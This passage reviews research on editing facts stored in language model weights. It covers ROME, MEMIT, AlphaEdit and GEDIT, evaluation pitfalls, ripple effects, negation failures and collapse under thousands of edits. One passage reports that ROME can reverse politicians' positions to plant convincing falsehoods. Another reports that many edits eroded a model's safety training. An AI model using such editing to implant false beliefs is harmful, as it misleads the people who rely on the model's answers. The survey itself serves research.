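Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows how much each state helps recover the right answer. Over 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues also restored the contributions of individual modules at that token, and recovered up to 6.6 points with feed-forward networks but only 1.6 with attention. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that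 attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### A new value for one key

Each feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first turns the token's state into a list of numbers that Meng and colleagues treat as a key. The second, *W*, multiplies the key *k* to give a value, *Wk*, which the layer adds to the token's state. They interpret the key as identifying the subject and the value as holding what the model can recall about it. ROME changes only the *W* of one layer.

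Suppose an engineer wants the model to put the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first finds the subject's key, *k*\*, by running the model on "The Space Needle" after 50 random snippets of text and averaging the keys at the last token. Next it searches for a value, *v*\*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower stays a tower. Finally, ROME changes the weights so that the key produces the new value:

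new *W* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ ÷ (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Of all the edits that give *k*\* its new value, this one changes the values of ordinary keys the least, measured by total squared change. In terms of Störk's formula, this edit causes the least forgetting within that layer.

Multiplying the new weights by any other key *k* shows what else happens. Its value moves by

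(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) ÷ (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

This is the spam filter's formula with *C*⁻¹ in the middle. Every other key's value shifts along the same line, away from Seattle and towards Paris or the reverse, but by a different amount. Suppose keys have two numbers, and in ordinary text the first is typically three times as large as the second, so *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited key is (1, 1). Without *C*, the values for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each shift half as much as the edited key's value. With *C*, the value for (1, 0) shifts 10% as much and the value for (0, 1) shifts 90% as much. Including *C* therefore makes ROME change a key's value less if the key resembles the edited one only in common ways, and more if it resembles it in rare ways.

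The choice of token matters as much as the formula, because the key comes from the end of the subject's name and later words can't influence it. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle opened in the year" therefore give the same key, and the edit replaces the value for both. The model keeps the opening year only if *v*\* happens to preserve it. But a prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" has a different subject and a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits.

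### The scores in 2022

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. The model initially gives these statements a low probability, so a successful edit has to change its predictions substantially. Each statement comes with reworded prompts and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still right. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL.

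| Method | New answer likelier than old, edited prompt | New answer likelier than old, reworded prompts | Old answer likelier than new, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a trained network that predicts weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
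| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either failed to generalise or damaged neighbouring facts, while ROME did well on both. On a larger model, GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. The text that edited models wrote also looked convincing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with "a fellow physician" and inventing the first vaccine, but still gave physics as Robert Millikan's field.

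These scores test less than they seem to. Each one compares the probabilities of only two answers, so an edit succeeds if "Paris" is more probable than "Seattle", even if the model would actually output something else. The neighbours are all other subjects, so the table wouldn't show whether the edit had also changed the Space Needle's opening year.

### Whether the location matters

If locate-then-edit works like ordinary debugging, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it separately at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

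Tracing barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers tracing results and edit success were hardly related. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

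Part of the reason may be that ROME worked at nearly every layer. It achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they scored reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they used other editing methods whose success varied more. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in the noisy-prompt task, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

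Their explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Tracing did help Meng and colleagues decide which token and which kind of module to edit, and Hase and colleagues don't dispute that. They worked with short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models may differ. Still, an engineer who traces an error to layer 17 has not found the one place to correct it, as they would by finding the line about 50 euros.

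### Ripple effects

Correcting one fact in a language model should usually change some of its other answers but not others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces six tests of this. Its running example is an invented edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a brother of the singer Prince.

| Test | What should hold after the edit |
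|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also a sibling of Nicholas |
| Composition, forwards | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
| Composition, backwards | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas |
| Alias | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

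They counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the model had got right before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEND and MEMIT (an extension of ROME for many facts at once) averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but the other tests were harder. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition.

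ROME's formula predicts some of this. An alias of the subject probably gives a similar key, so the model retrieves the new value for it too. The model's answer about whether Nicholas has a sibling called Prince depends on Nicholas's key, which the edit was designed not to affect. For the same reason, ROME can do well on neighbouring subjects and still fail to update what the model says about other people the new fact concerns.

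The worst result is for relation specificity, because the edits broke answers that had been right. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL kept only 37.6% of its right answers about other attributes of the edited subject, and the other two methods did about as badly. The 2022 scores did not show this because they were based on questions about other subjects, whereas every question about Prince uses the key whose value has just changed.

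Well-known subjects are harder to edit consistently, apparently because more facts depend on each one. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that, in tests by Zhong and colleagues, edited models also performed worse as the number of steps needed to answer a question rose from two to four. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, describes logical generalisation as the hardest kind of ripple. It also reports that Qin and colleagues analyse ripples through the similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and a related one. This similarity is the inner product that governs side effects in any network.

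### Which other facts should change

Cohen and colleagues needed to know the right answers to their questions, so they wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, such as "sibling" and "mother". Some rules are pure logic, since anyone's sibling has that person as a sibling too. Others depend on how the change is supposed to have happened. In one example, they move Rome from Italy to France and expect the language spoken in Rome to change as well. That makes sense if Rome had always been French, but not if France had annexed it last week, because people there would still speak Italian.

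Philosophers study this problem as belief revision. Suppose a model's answers imply that the actress Danielle Darrieux grew up with French-speaking parents, and that people's mother tongue is the language their parents speak to them. An engineer then changes her mother tongue from French to English. To stay consistent with the edit, the model must reject at least one of the other two claims, but logic doesn't determine which. Her parents may have spoken English, or she may be an exception to the rule. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues' question about the prime minister's new address is open for the same reason.

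So a low ripple score can mean that the edit failed, or that the model now gives a different but equally consistent set of answers. The second explanation is possible for the language of Rome but not for the mother of Prince. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect, so they didn't test distant ones, such as whether changing the capital of France alters the population of Poland.

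The difficulty is greatest for invented facts, because nobody can look up what else would be true if Darrieux's mother tongue were English. When an engineer corrects a real error, she can look up the answers to related questions, even if she can't derive them from the correction. This is a good reason to test editing methods on mistakes that models actually make.

### When the model answers freely

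*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly. The questions came from a set of 19,249 taken from three public quizzes, and each method inserted the right answers one edit at a time. Earlier publications had reported success rates of about 96%, but the edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat answered only 38.5% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning one layer did best, at 61.1%, followed by ROME at 58.5%. GRACE, which stores corrections beside the model, scored 1.2%.

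The questions were only slightly harder than the usual ones. Most of the gap came from how researchers had been scoring the answers, particularly their use of teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that in this practice, the tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer and checks its prediction for each token of that answer separately. For example, one question in Yang and colleagues' set asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If the edited model gets "Horacio" wrong, the tester still supplies it, and the model can earn credit for "Coppola". The test also stops where the correct answer stops, so nobody sees what the model would have written next.

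Yang and colleagues measured each of these allowances on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. In the table, each row removes one more of them.

| Test | Fine-tuning one layer | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as in the edit, correct answer supplied | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
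| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| No credit for partly right answers | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

The last row accounts for the largest drop for every method except GRACE. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". It is debatable whether this counts as a failed edit, since the edit did insert the fact. A person reading the answer would still be misinformed, and the edit is a likely cause, because ROME's search for a new value rewards only the target words.

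ROME did better on the CounterFact statements it was first tested on. Under the strict test, it produced the new answer in 84% to 88% of cases for the edited prompt, depending on the model, but in only 42% to 49% for reworded prompts. Teacher forcing can't explain the low figure for reworded prompts, because ROME did no better on them when the tester supplied the correct answer. The 96.4% from 2022 probably reflects the easier standard, under which the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one.

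So ROME usually removes the observed error but often misses the same error when it is phrased differently. Side effects on unrelated questions were small after a single edit, but they grow quickly as edits accumulate, as the next section discusses.

### Danielle Darrieux and the word "not"

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the simplest and most damaging test. The paper took edits such as the one that changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English, and gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The model completed it with "English".

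They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also ran the experiment in reverse, editing the model to complete "is not" with "English" and then asking what her mother language *is*. If the edit had captured the meaning of the sentence, the model would answer "English" only when the question matched the edit. The table shows how often Llama-3 gave exactly the target answer, from the lowest of the nine methods to the highest.

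| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 96–98% | 76–86% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 94–96% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 77–96% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 59–74% | 34–56% |

The edits worked less reliably on Qwen2.5, but the pattern was similar. With MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the target answer to 93.4% of the matching prompts and 72.2% of the negated ones.

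The way ROME and its successors choose a key largely explains this. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" are identical up to the end of her name. The model computes the key at "Darrieux", before it reaches "not", so the key is the same for both prompts and the edited weights return the same new value. Later layers could in principle combine that value with "not" to produce a different answer, but the search for the value used only prompts ending in "is", so it did not favor values that later layers would combine correctly with "not".

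Liu and colleagues make a more general argument by comparing editing with adversarial attacks. In one such attack, someone alters an image of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier labels it a gibbon. These attacks succeed because a network contains shortcuts, and a search for the smallest change that produces a given output tends to find them. Editing methods also search for a small change that produces a given output, but they change the weights instead of the image. They are given cases where the model should output "English", but none where it should not. Liu and colleagues conclude that precision and real understanding of the new fact are conflicting goals, and that this conflict is intrinsic to this kind of editing.

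Their experiments support a somewhat weaker claim. They say that every method collapses on every dataset, but on Wiki-CounterFact, Llama-3 repeated the target after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases. They also don't report how the unedited models completed the negated prompts. "Not English" was already a true completion before the edit, so some of the models may have been giving it all along. The reversed experiment is better evidence. An unedited model would normally complete "is" with "French", so if it produces "English" after an edit about what her language is *not*, the edit must have caused the change. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, so general damage may have contributed to the results.

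In a second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3 had completed at least 95% of the edited prompts as intended, but it accepted only 46% to 77% of the new statements, depending on the method. Qwen2.5 accepted 27% to 37%. On MQuAKE, Llama-3 accepted 16% to 34%. These scores are a little too low because they leave out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. They can also be too high, because a damaged model that called everything true would get full marks. Even so, scores of around a third or less suggest that the models had not really learned the new facts.

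Single edits can be just as shallow. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, used ROME to reverse politicians' recorded positions, to see whether someone could use editing to spread falsehoods. After one edit, Llama-3.1's answer included the claim that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, but no evidence for it. Unedited models usually give evidence for such answers. Mistral's answer included the same claim, followed by a remark that it was "a bit misleading" and a description of her support for gun control. The edit had changed the first sentence of the answer but not the rest of what the model could recall about her.

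### Leakage through shared words

Edits that fail to carry over to questions with the same meaning can also change the model's answers to questions that are only worded similarly. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that language models often represent two sentences as similar because they share words, even when their meanings differ. They therefore expected edits to affect unrelated prompts that shared the edit's wording. To test this, they edited CounterFact facts with AlphaEdit and then gave the model two kinds of prompt about other subjects. One kind reused the edit's wording with a different name, and the other asked for the same information in quite different words.

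The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts that shared wording with the edit and 49.3% of those that didn't. The edited answer, or another one from the same relation, appeared among the 50 most likely tokens for 8.5% of the prompts with shared wording and 4.3% of those without. Both comparisons support the idea that shared wording makes side effects more likely. But the 7-point difference is small compared with the 49% that changed without shared wording, so most of the changes must have another cause. A changed token also isn't necessarily a regression, since the model may have just started its sentence differently.

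This suggests including prompts in a regression suite that copy the edit's wording but ask about someone else. Such prompts are more likely than others to reveal damage, though they won't reveal all of it.

### Attempts to do better

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts, not as a practical repair tool, and warned that an edited model will still guess plausible details with no basis. Others have kept improving the method, including Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), four of whom also worked on the negation study. Their paper, *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, addresses a problem with MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers because one layer can rarely produce the whole change without disturbing other facts. MEMIT works out the ideal state for the last of these layers and gives each earlier layer a share of the change needed to reach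 it. The paper showed that a change made in layer 4 of Llama-3 has turned well away from its original direction by layer 8. The new method instead works out the ideal state for the first edited layer and runs the model forward to get the states that the later layers should have.

This raised accuracy on freely written answers after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 94.3% to 99.8% for the edited prompts and from 48.0% to 61.0% for reworded ones. Unrelated outputs also changed less. But the main experiments include no negated prompts, and the method still attaches the new fact to the last token of the subject's name, where a later "not" can't affect it.

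One could add negated prompts to the search for the new value, so that it had to work with both "is" and "is not". But someone would first have to decide what the model should say after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", since "French", "Spanish" and "Korean" would all be acceptable. Liu, Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they scored their test, because they could say which answer was wrong but there was no single right one. Cao and colleagues changed the goal of the edit in a different way. They noticed that an edited model could produce evidence for its new claim if the prompt demanded it, and they developed a version of ROME that aligns claim and evidence without such a prompt. They point out that this also makes editing more useful to anyone who wants to plant a convincing lie.

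Cohen and colleagues got their best results without changing the model's weights. They put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asked the question. The model could use the whole sentence, including who was whose sibling, to answer. On the ripple tests, this method beat ROME by more than 10 points with GPT-NeoX and by 29 points with LLaMA, which is consistent with Ren and colleagues' later results for external stores of facts.

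The drawback is that something has to choose which stored facts to put in front of each question. Rizwan and colleagues had found earlier that shared words can also mislead systems that choose facts by similarity. When the right fact is in the prompt, though, the remaining mistakes are less harmful. In a sample of LLaMA's failures on the ripple tests, 71% of those with the fact in the prompt were non-answers such as "unknown" and 18% were wrong or irrelevant, compared with 45% and 34.5% after ROME edits.

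## Making thousands of edits to one model

A language model needs repeated corrections because facts change and users keep finding mistakes. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues, 2025) lists 834 changes between two successive versions of the Android programming interface, and 104 between versions 1.9 and 2.0 of NumPy, a numerical computing library. A model that writes code for either one needs an edit for every change that matters to its users.

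Side effects too small to notice in one edit become serious over a long sequence. If each edit broke one in 10,000 of the model's right answers at random, a regression suite of 1,000 questions would usually miss the damage from a single edit. But the model would lose about 10% of its right answers after 1,000 edits and about 63% after 10,000.

Real edits have hidden side effects of this kind. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 ROME edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on a fresh copy of the model. Under their strict marking, the model got about 21% of questions about neighbouring subjects right both before and after editing, but the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Several such falls in a row can change the answer, though a single one rarely does.

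### From gradual forgetting to collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly applied the popular editing methods of the time to one model. At first the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly lost the ability to write coherent text, recall any of its edits or take in a new one.

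A single edit can sometimes severely damage a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some single ROME edits did this in all three models it covers, pushing perplexity above 1,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step. In most of the damaging edits, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. An engineer could catch these edits by measuring perplexity after each one, but that would give little warning of damage that builds up slowly.

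After many edits, the weights of an edited layer are the original weights plus the sum of all the updates. Methods like ROME choose each update to change the layer's outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible, but they estimate what ordinary keys look like only once, from the unedited model. As updates accumulate, the edited layers pass different states to later layers. The keys in those later layers drift from the estimate, so each new update protects the old knowledge a little less well. This feedback probably contributes to the sudden collapse.

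In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's internal states on 1,000 factual prompts, made 2,000 edits, and recorded the states again. With older editing methods, the states had drifted well away from where they started.

The amount of change is a poor predictor of the damage, because the damage depends on which directions the updates change. Liu and colleagues measured how much the accumulated updates altered the values for ordinary keys, and found that one method could alter them more than another and still preserve more correct answers.

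### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit tries to keep every update out of the directions that existing knowledge uses. It takes the projection that protected the colleague's email in the spam filter and applies it to layers of a language model.

1. The program runs the model on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collects their keys in a matrix, *K*₀.
2. It computes *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, whose eigenvalues measure how strongly these keys use each direction. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so the method treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01.
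3. From the free directions it builds a matrix *P*, which keeps the part of a key that lies in them and removes the rest. *PK*₀ is therefore almost zero.
4. It multiplies each update Δ by *P* before adding it to the weights. Since (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ ≈ *WK*₀, the sampled facts keep their values almost exactly, whatever Δ is.
5. It chooses the Δ that best gives the new facts their values, with penalties for a large update and for disturbing the keys of earlier edits.

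MEMIT has to trade new facts against old ones in step 5. AlphaEdit doesn't, because *P* already protects the old ones.

This protection requires larger updates. Suppose keys have three numbers and only the third direction is free. To move the value for the key (1, 1, 0.5) by 1, an unrestricted update needs a change of size 0.67. A projected update can work only through the third number, so it needs a change of size 2. Any unsampled input that uses the third direction is then subject to an update three times as large.

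Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 and scored them by the lenient 2022 standard, which only compares the probabilities of two answers.

| Method | New answer likelier, edited prompt | New answer likelier, reworded prompts | Old answer likelier, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
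| RECT, which drops the smallest weight changes | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit reports that adding its projection to existing methods improved them by 36.7% on average. The method also kept the model's scores on six general language tests steady through 3,000 edits, while scores under the other methods were falling toward zero by 2,000.

A model that outputs nonsense gets about 50% on each of these comparisons, so the models edited with ROME and MEMIT were almost completely broken. AlphaEdit did far better, but its score on neighbouring subjects also fell from 89.5% more than halfway to 50%. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys as the unedited model computes them, not every fact a user might ask about.

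Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same scores. But the edited models wrote incoherent text, even after the researchers replaced a faulty part of the code that generated it. They couldn't tell whether the editing or another bug was the cause.

They also tried newer models. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, where fewer than half the edits succeeded. They suspect this is because Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before using it, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for.

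When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its score on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. So editing facts eventually damaged unrelated safety training.

One of their results is hard to believe. On CounterFact, all four models fell to about 50% after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may be an artefact. GPT-J's earlier drop may be one too, because Liu and colleagues measured GPT-J at 99.3% after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, by the same measure and under harsher conditions.

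### Edits in batches and edits one at a time

Fang and colleagues made their 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so they changed the weights only 20 times. Users don't report errors a hundred at a time, and an engineer who fixed each error as it came in would change the weights 2,000 times to make the same number of edits.

Liu and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. They counted an answer only if it was the model's most probable output. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The film reviews test whether the model can still tell praise from criticism, and guessing would score 50%.

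| Method | Edits that worked, after 2,000 | Neighbouring subjects right | Film reviews right | Edits that worked, after 5,000 | Neighbouring subjects right | Film reviews right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3% | 21.3% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 21.6% | 96.5% |
| EMMET, ROME for several facts at once | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0% | 0.6% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
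| HSE, MEMIT with protection for earlier edits | 97.0% | 18.4% | 94.5% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 54.0% |
| GEDIT, their own method | 98.4% | 20.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 15.0% | 94.0% |

AlphaEdit had destroyed the model by 2,000 edits, although it had done well with the same number in batches. HSE lasted longer but had fallen to zero by 7,000. The damage showed earlier on the film reviews, where the model did barely better than guessing at 5,000 edits, even though 87% of its edits still worked. All the methods in the table include some protection for earlier edits. Liu and colleagues, citing Thede and colleagues (2025) among others, say that without such protection, edits made one at a time usually ruin a model within a few hundred steps.

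Collapse also depends on the model and the facts being edited. On GPT-J, 83.7% of AlphaEdit's edits still worked after all 10,000, although the share of right answers about neighbouring subjects had dropped from about 14% to 3.6%. On the same Llama model, AlphaEdit's success rate was still 84.2% after 5,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of ordinary questions and answers. CounterFact may be harder because its edits contradict what the model has learned. Liu and colleagues stored the weights at low precision to save time, and the rounding may have hurt methods that make thousands of small changes.

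Results improved quickly as batches got larger. An engineer could therefore collect a hundred corrections and apply them together, but users would keep seeing the known errors until then.

### Choosing what to protect

GEDIT differs from AlphaEdit in which directions it protects and in how hard it pushes each edit.

Keys from ordinary text vary much more in some directions than in others. GEDIT ranks the directions by this variation and blocks all updates in the top ones, which together account for a set share of the total variation, such as 90%. In one layer of Llama 3, where a key has 14,336 numbers, this blocks 9,104 directions and leaves 5,232 open. GEDIT allows updates in the open directions but penalises them according to their expected effect on the layer's output.

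To test this part separately, Liu and colleagues gave AlphaEdit the same set of protected directions and changed nothing else. After 10,000 single edits to Llama 3, its success rate was 77.8% instead of zero, and it got 10.1% of the neighbouring subjects right instead of none. This is good evidence that AlphaEdit collapsed because of the directions it had used, and that projection can keep working over a long sequence of edits.

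The second part concerns the penalty that keeps updates small. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a single edit, the method achieves only a fraction

*E* ÷ (1 + *E*)

of the intended change in value. Here *E*, which they call editability, measures how much of the key lies in open directions, divided by the strength of the penalty. AlphaEdit and MEMIT follow the same rule with their own versions of *E*. In the three-number example, the open part of the key is 0.5² = 0.25. With a penalty of 1, AlphaEdit would make 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, of the intended change, and the edit would probably fail. Another edit, with most of its key in the open direction, would get nearly the full change and do more damage than it had to.

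GEDIT sets the penalty for each edit so that *E* is the same for every edit. If *E* is 2, each edit makes two thirds of the intended change. The proof doesn't extend to batches, in which edits can conflict.

After 10,000 single edits with GEDIT, Llama 3's MMLU score had fallen from 62% to 58%. With the other methods in that comparison, it fell to about 10% within the first few thousand edits. The whole GEDIT run took 12 hours. GEDIT slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, the share of neighbouring subjects that the model got right fell from 20.6% to 15.0%. The method also needs tuning. On GPT-J, protecting 90% of the variation scored about 10 points higher than protecting 85% or 95%.

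### Code that has to run

Edits to a model that writes code are easier to check, because a computer can run the result. Chhetri and colleagues invented 140 changes to Python functions, so that no model could have seen them in training. In one, `max` returns the position of the largest item as well as its value. They applied the changes one after another to three code models, then gave the models problems that required the changed functions and problems that didn't. Each score is the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts passed all the tests. The unedited models score 1.00 on both sets.

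| Method | Changed functions (CodeLlama, CodeQwen, DeepSeek) | Unrelated problems (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE, which leaves the weights alone | 0.52, 0.58, 0.55 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.26, 0.42, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.33 |
| ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MALMEN | 0.00 throughout | 0.00 throughout |

The last four methods change weights, and all four wrecked every model. After PMET edits, CodeQwen wrote "defdefdef" over and over. Python accepts this as a name, so some of the programs compiled, but none worked.

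GRACE's scores for changed functions are inflated because a program can pass the tests by avoiding the changed function. Chhetri and colleagues measured how often this happened after single edits. On problems where CodeLlama would normally have used the function, the model edited with GRACE passed 41% of the time, but only 13% of its programs passed by using the new version. On ten further problems that could not be solved without the function, no method got more than 20% right on any model. GRACE therefore taught the models little about the new functions, though it did little harm.

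### Removing memorised text

Companies may also want to stop a model from reciting passages of its training data, for privacy or copyright reasons. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* by changing a few of the vectors that feed-forward networks add to the state, so that the next word of the passage becomes less likely. They removed 100 passages from OLMo-7B, one after another, changing about five vectors for each.

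Removing 50 passages did modest damage, raising the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.6 to 17.9. Removing 100 raised it by 53 on average and lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions by 15 points. When the same 100 passages were removed in three different orders, the rise in perplexity ranged from 1.5 to 108, so testing only one order could make 100 removals appear safe.

An older method, REVS, raised perplexity by only 2.1 after 100 passages, but 26% of the passages could still be recovered, compared with 3.7% for the new method. REVS makes about 376 vector changes per passage, so the number of changes is a poor measure of the harm.

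Hakimi and colleagues also looked for damage after single removals. Scores on general tests changed by less than 0.4 points. But in other contexts that called for the same words as the removed passage, the model failed on 19% of the predictions it had previously got right.

### Leaving the weights alone

An engineer can avoid accumulating changes to the weights by storing corrections outside them. The model then behaves exactly as before unless a stored correction applies, so locality depends entirely on how the system decides whether one applies.

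SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed along with their definition of scope, keeps a list of edits. A trained classifier estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of any edit. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

For each correction, GRACE stores the model's internal state at one layer as a key, together with a replacement state that leads to the right answer. When a new input produces a state within a set distance of a stored key, GRACE substitutes the replacement. If that distance is small, GRACE may miss rewordings of the corrected question, but a larger distance would also apply the correction to more unrelated questions.

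WISE makes a copy of one weight matrix and edits only the copy. For each input, it measures how much the copy's output would differ from the original's, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this design, describes how training increases the difference for edited questions and decreases it for unrelated ones. Many edits share the copy, so they can still interfere with one another.

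Liu and colleagues tested these methods too, with 2,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time on the same Llama model.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3% | 0.5% | 21.3% |
| SERAC | 60.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GRACE | 96.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| WISE | 82.3% | 47.4% | 20.1% |
| HSE (changes weights) | 97.0% | 71.3% | 18.4% |
| GEDIT (changes weights) | 98.4% | 68.4% | 20.6% |

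GRACE preserved nearly everything but hardly generalised, much as it did with the medical models. WISE generalised better but lost more of the edits. At this number of edits, the best weight-changing method beat all three on reworded prompts without doing more harm to neighbouring subjects. These scores cover only short completions, not the negated prompts and related facts on which weight edits did badly in the previous section.

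A store can also apply the wrong correction. Wang and colleagues describe a model that had been edited with an earlier method to give 2006 as the year an athletics competition began. When asked when the fifth season of a television series would come out, the model also answered "2006". Their own system checks its side memories after each round of edits, deletes the one with the most errors, and trains a new one on the failures.

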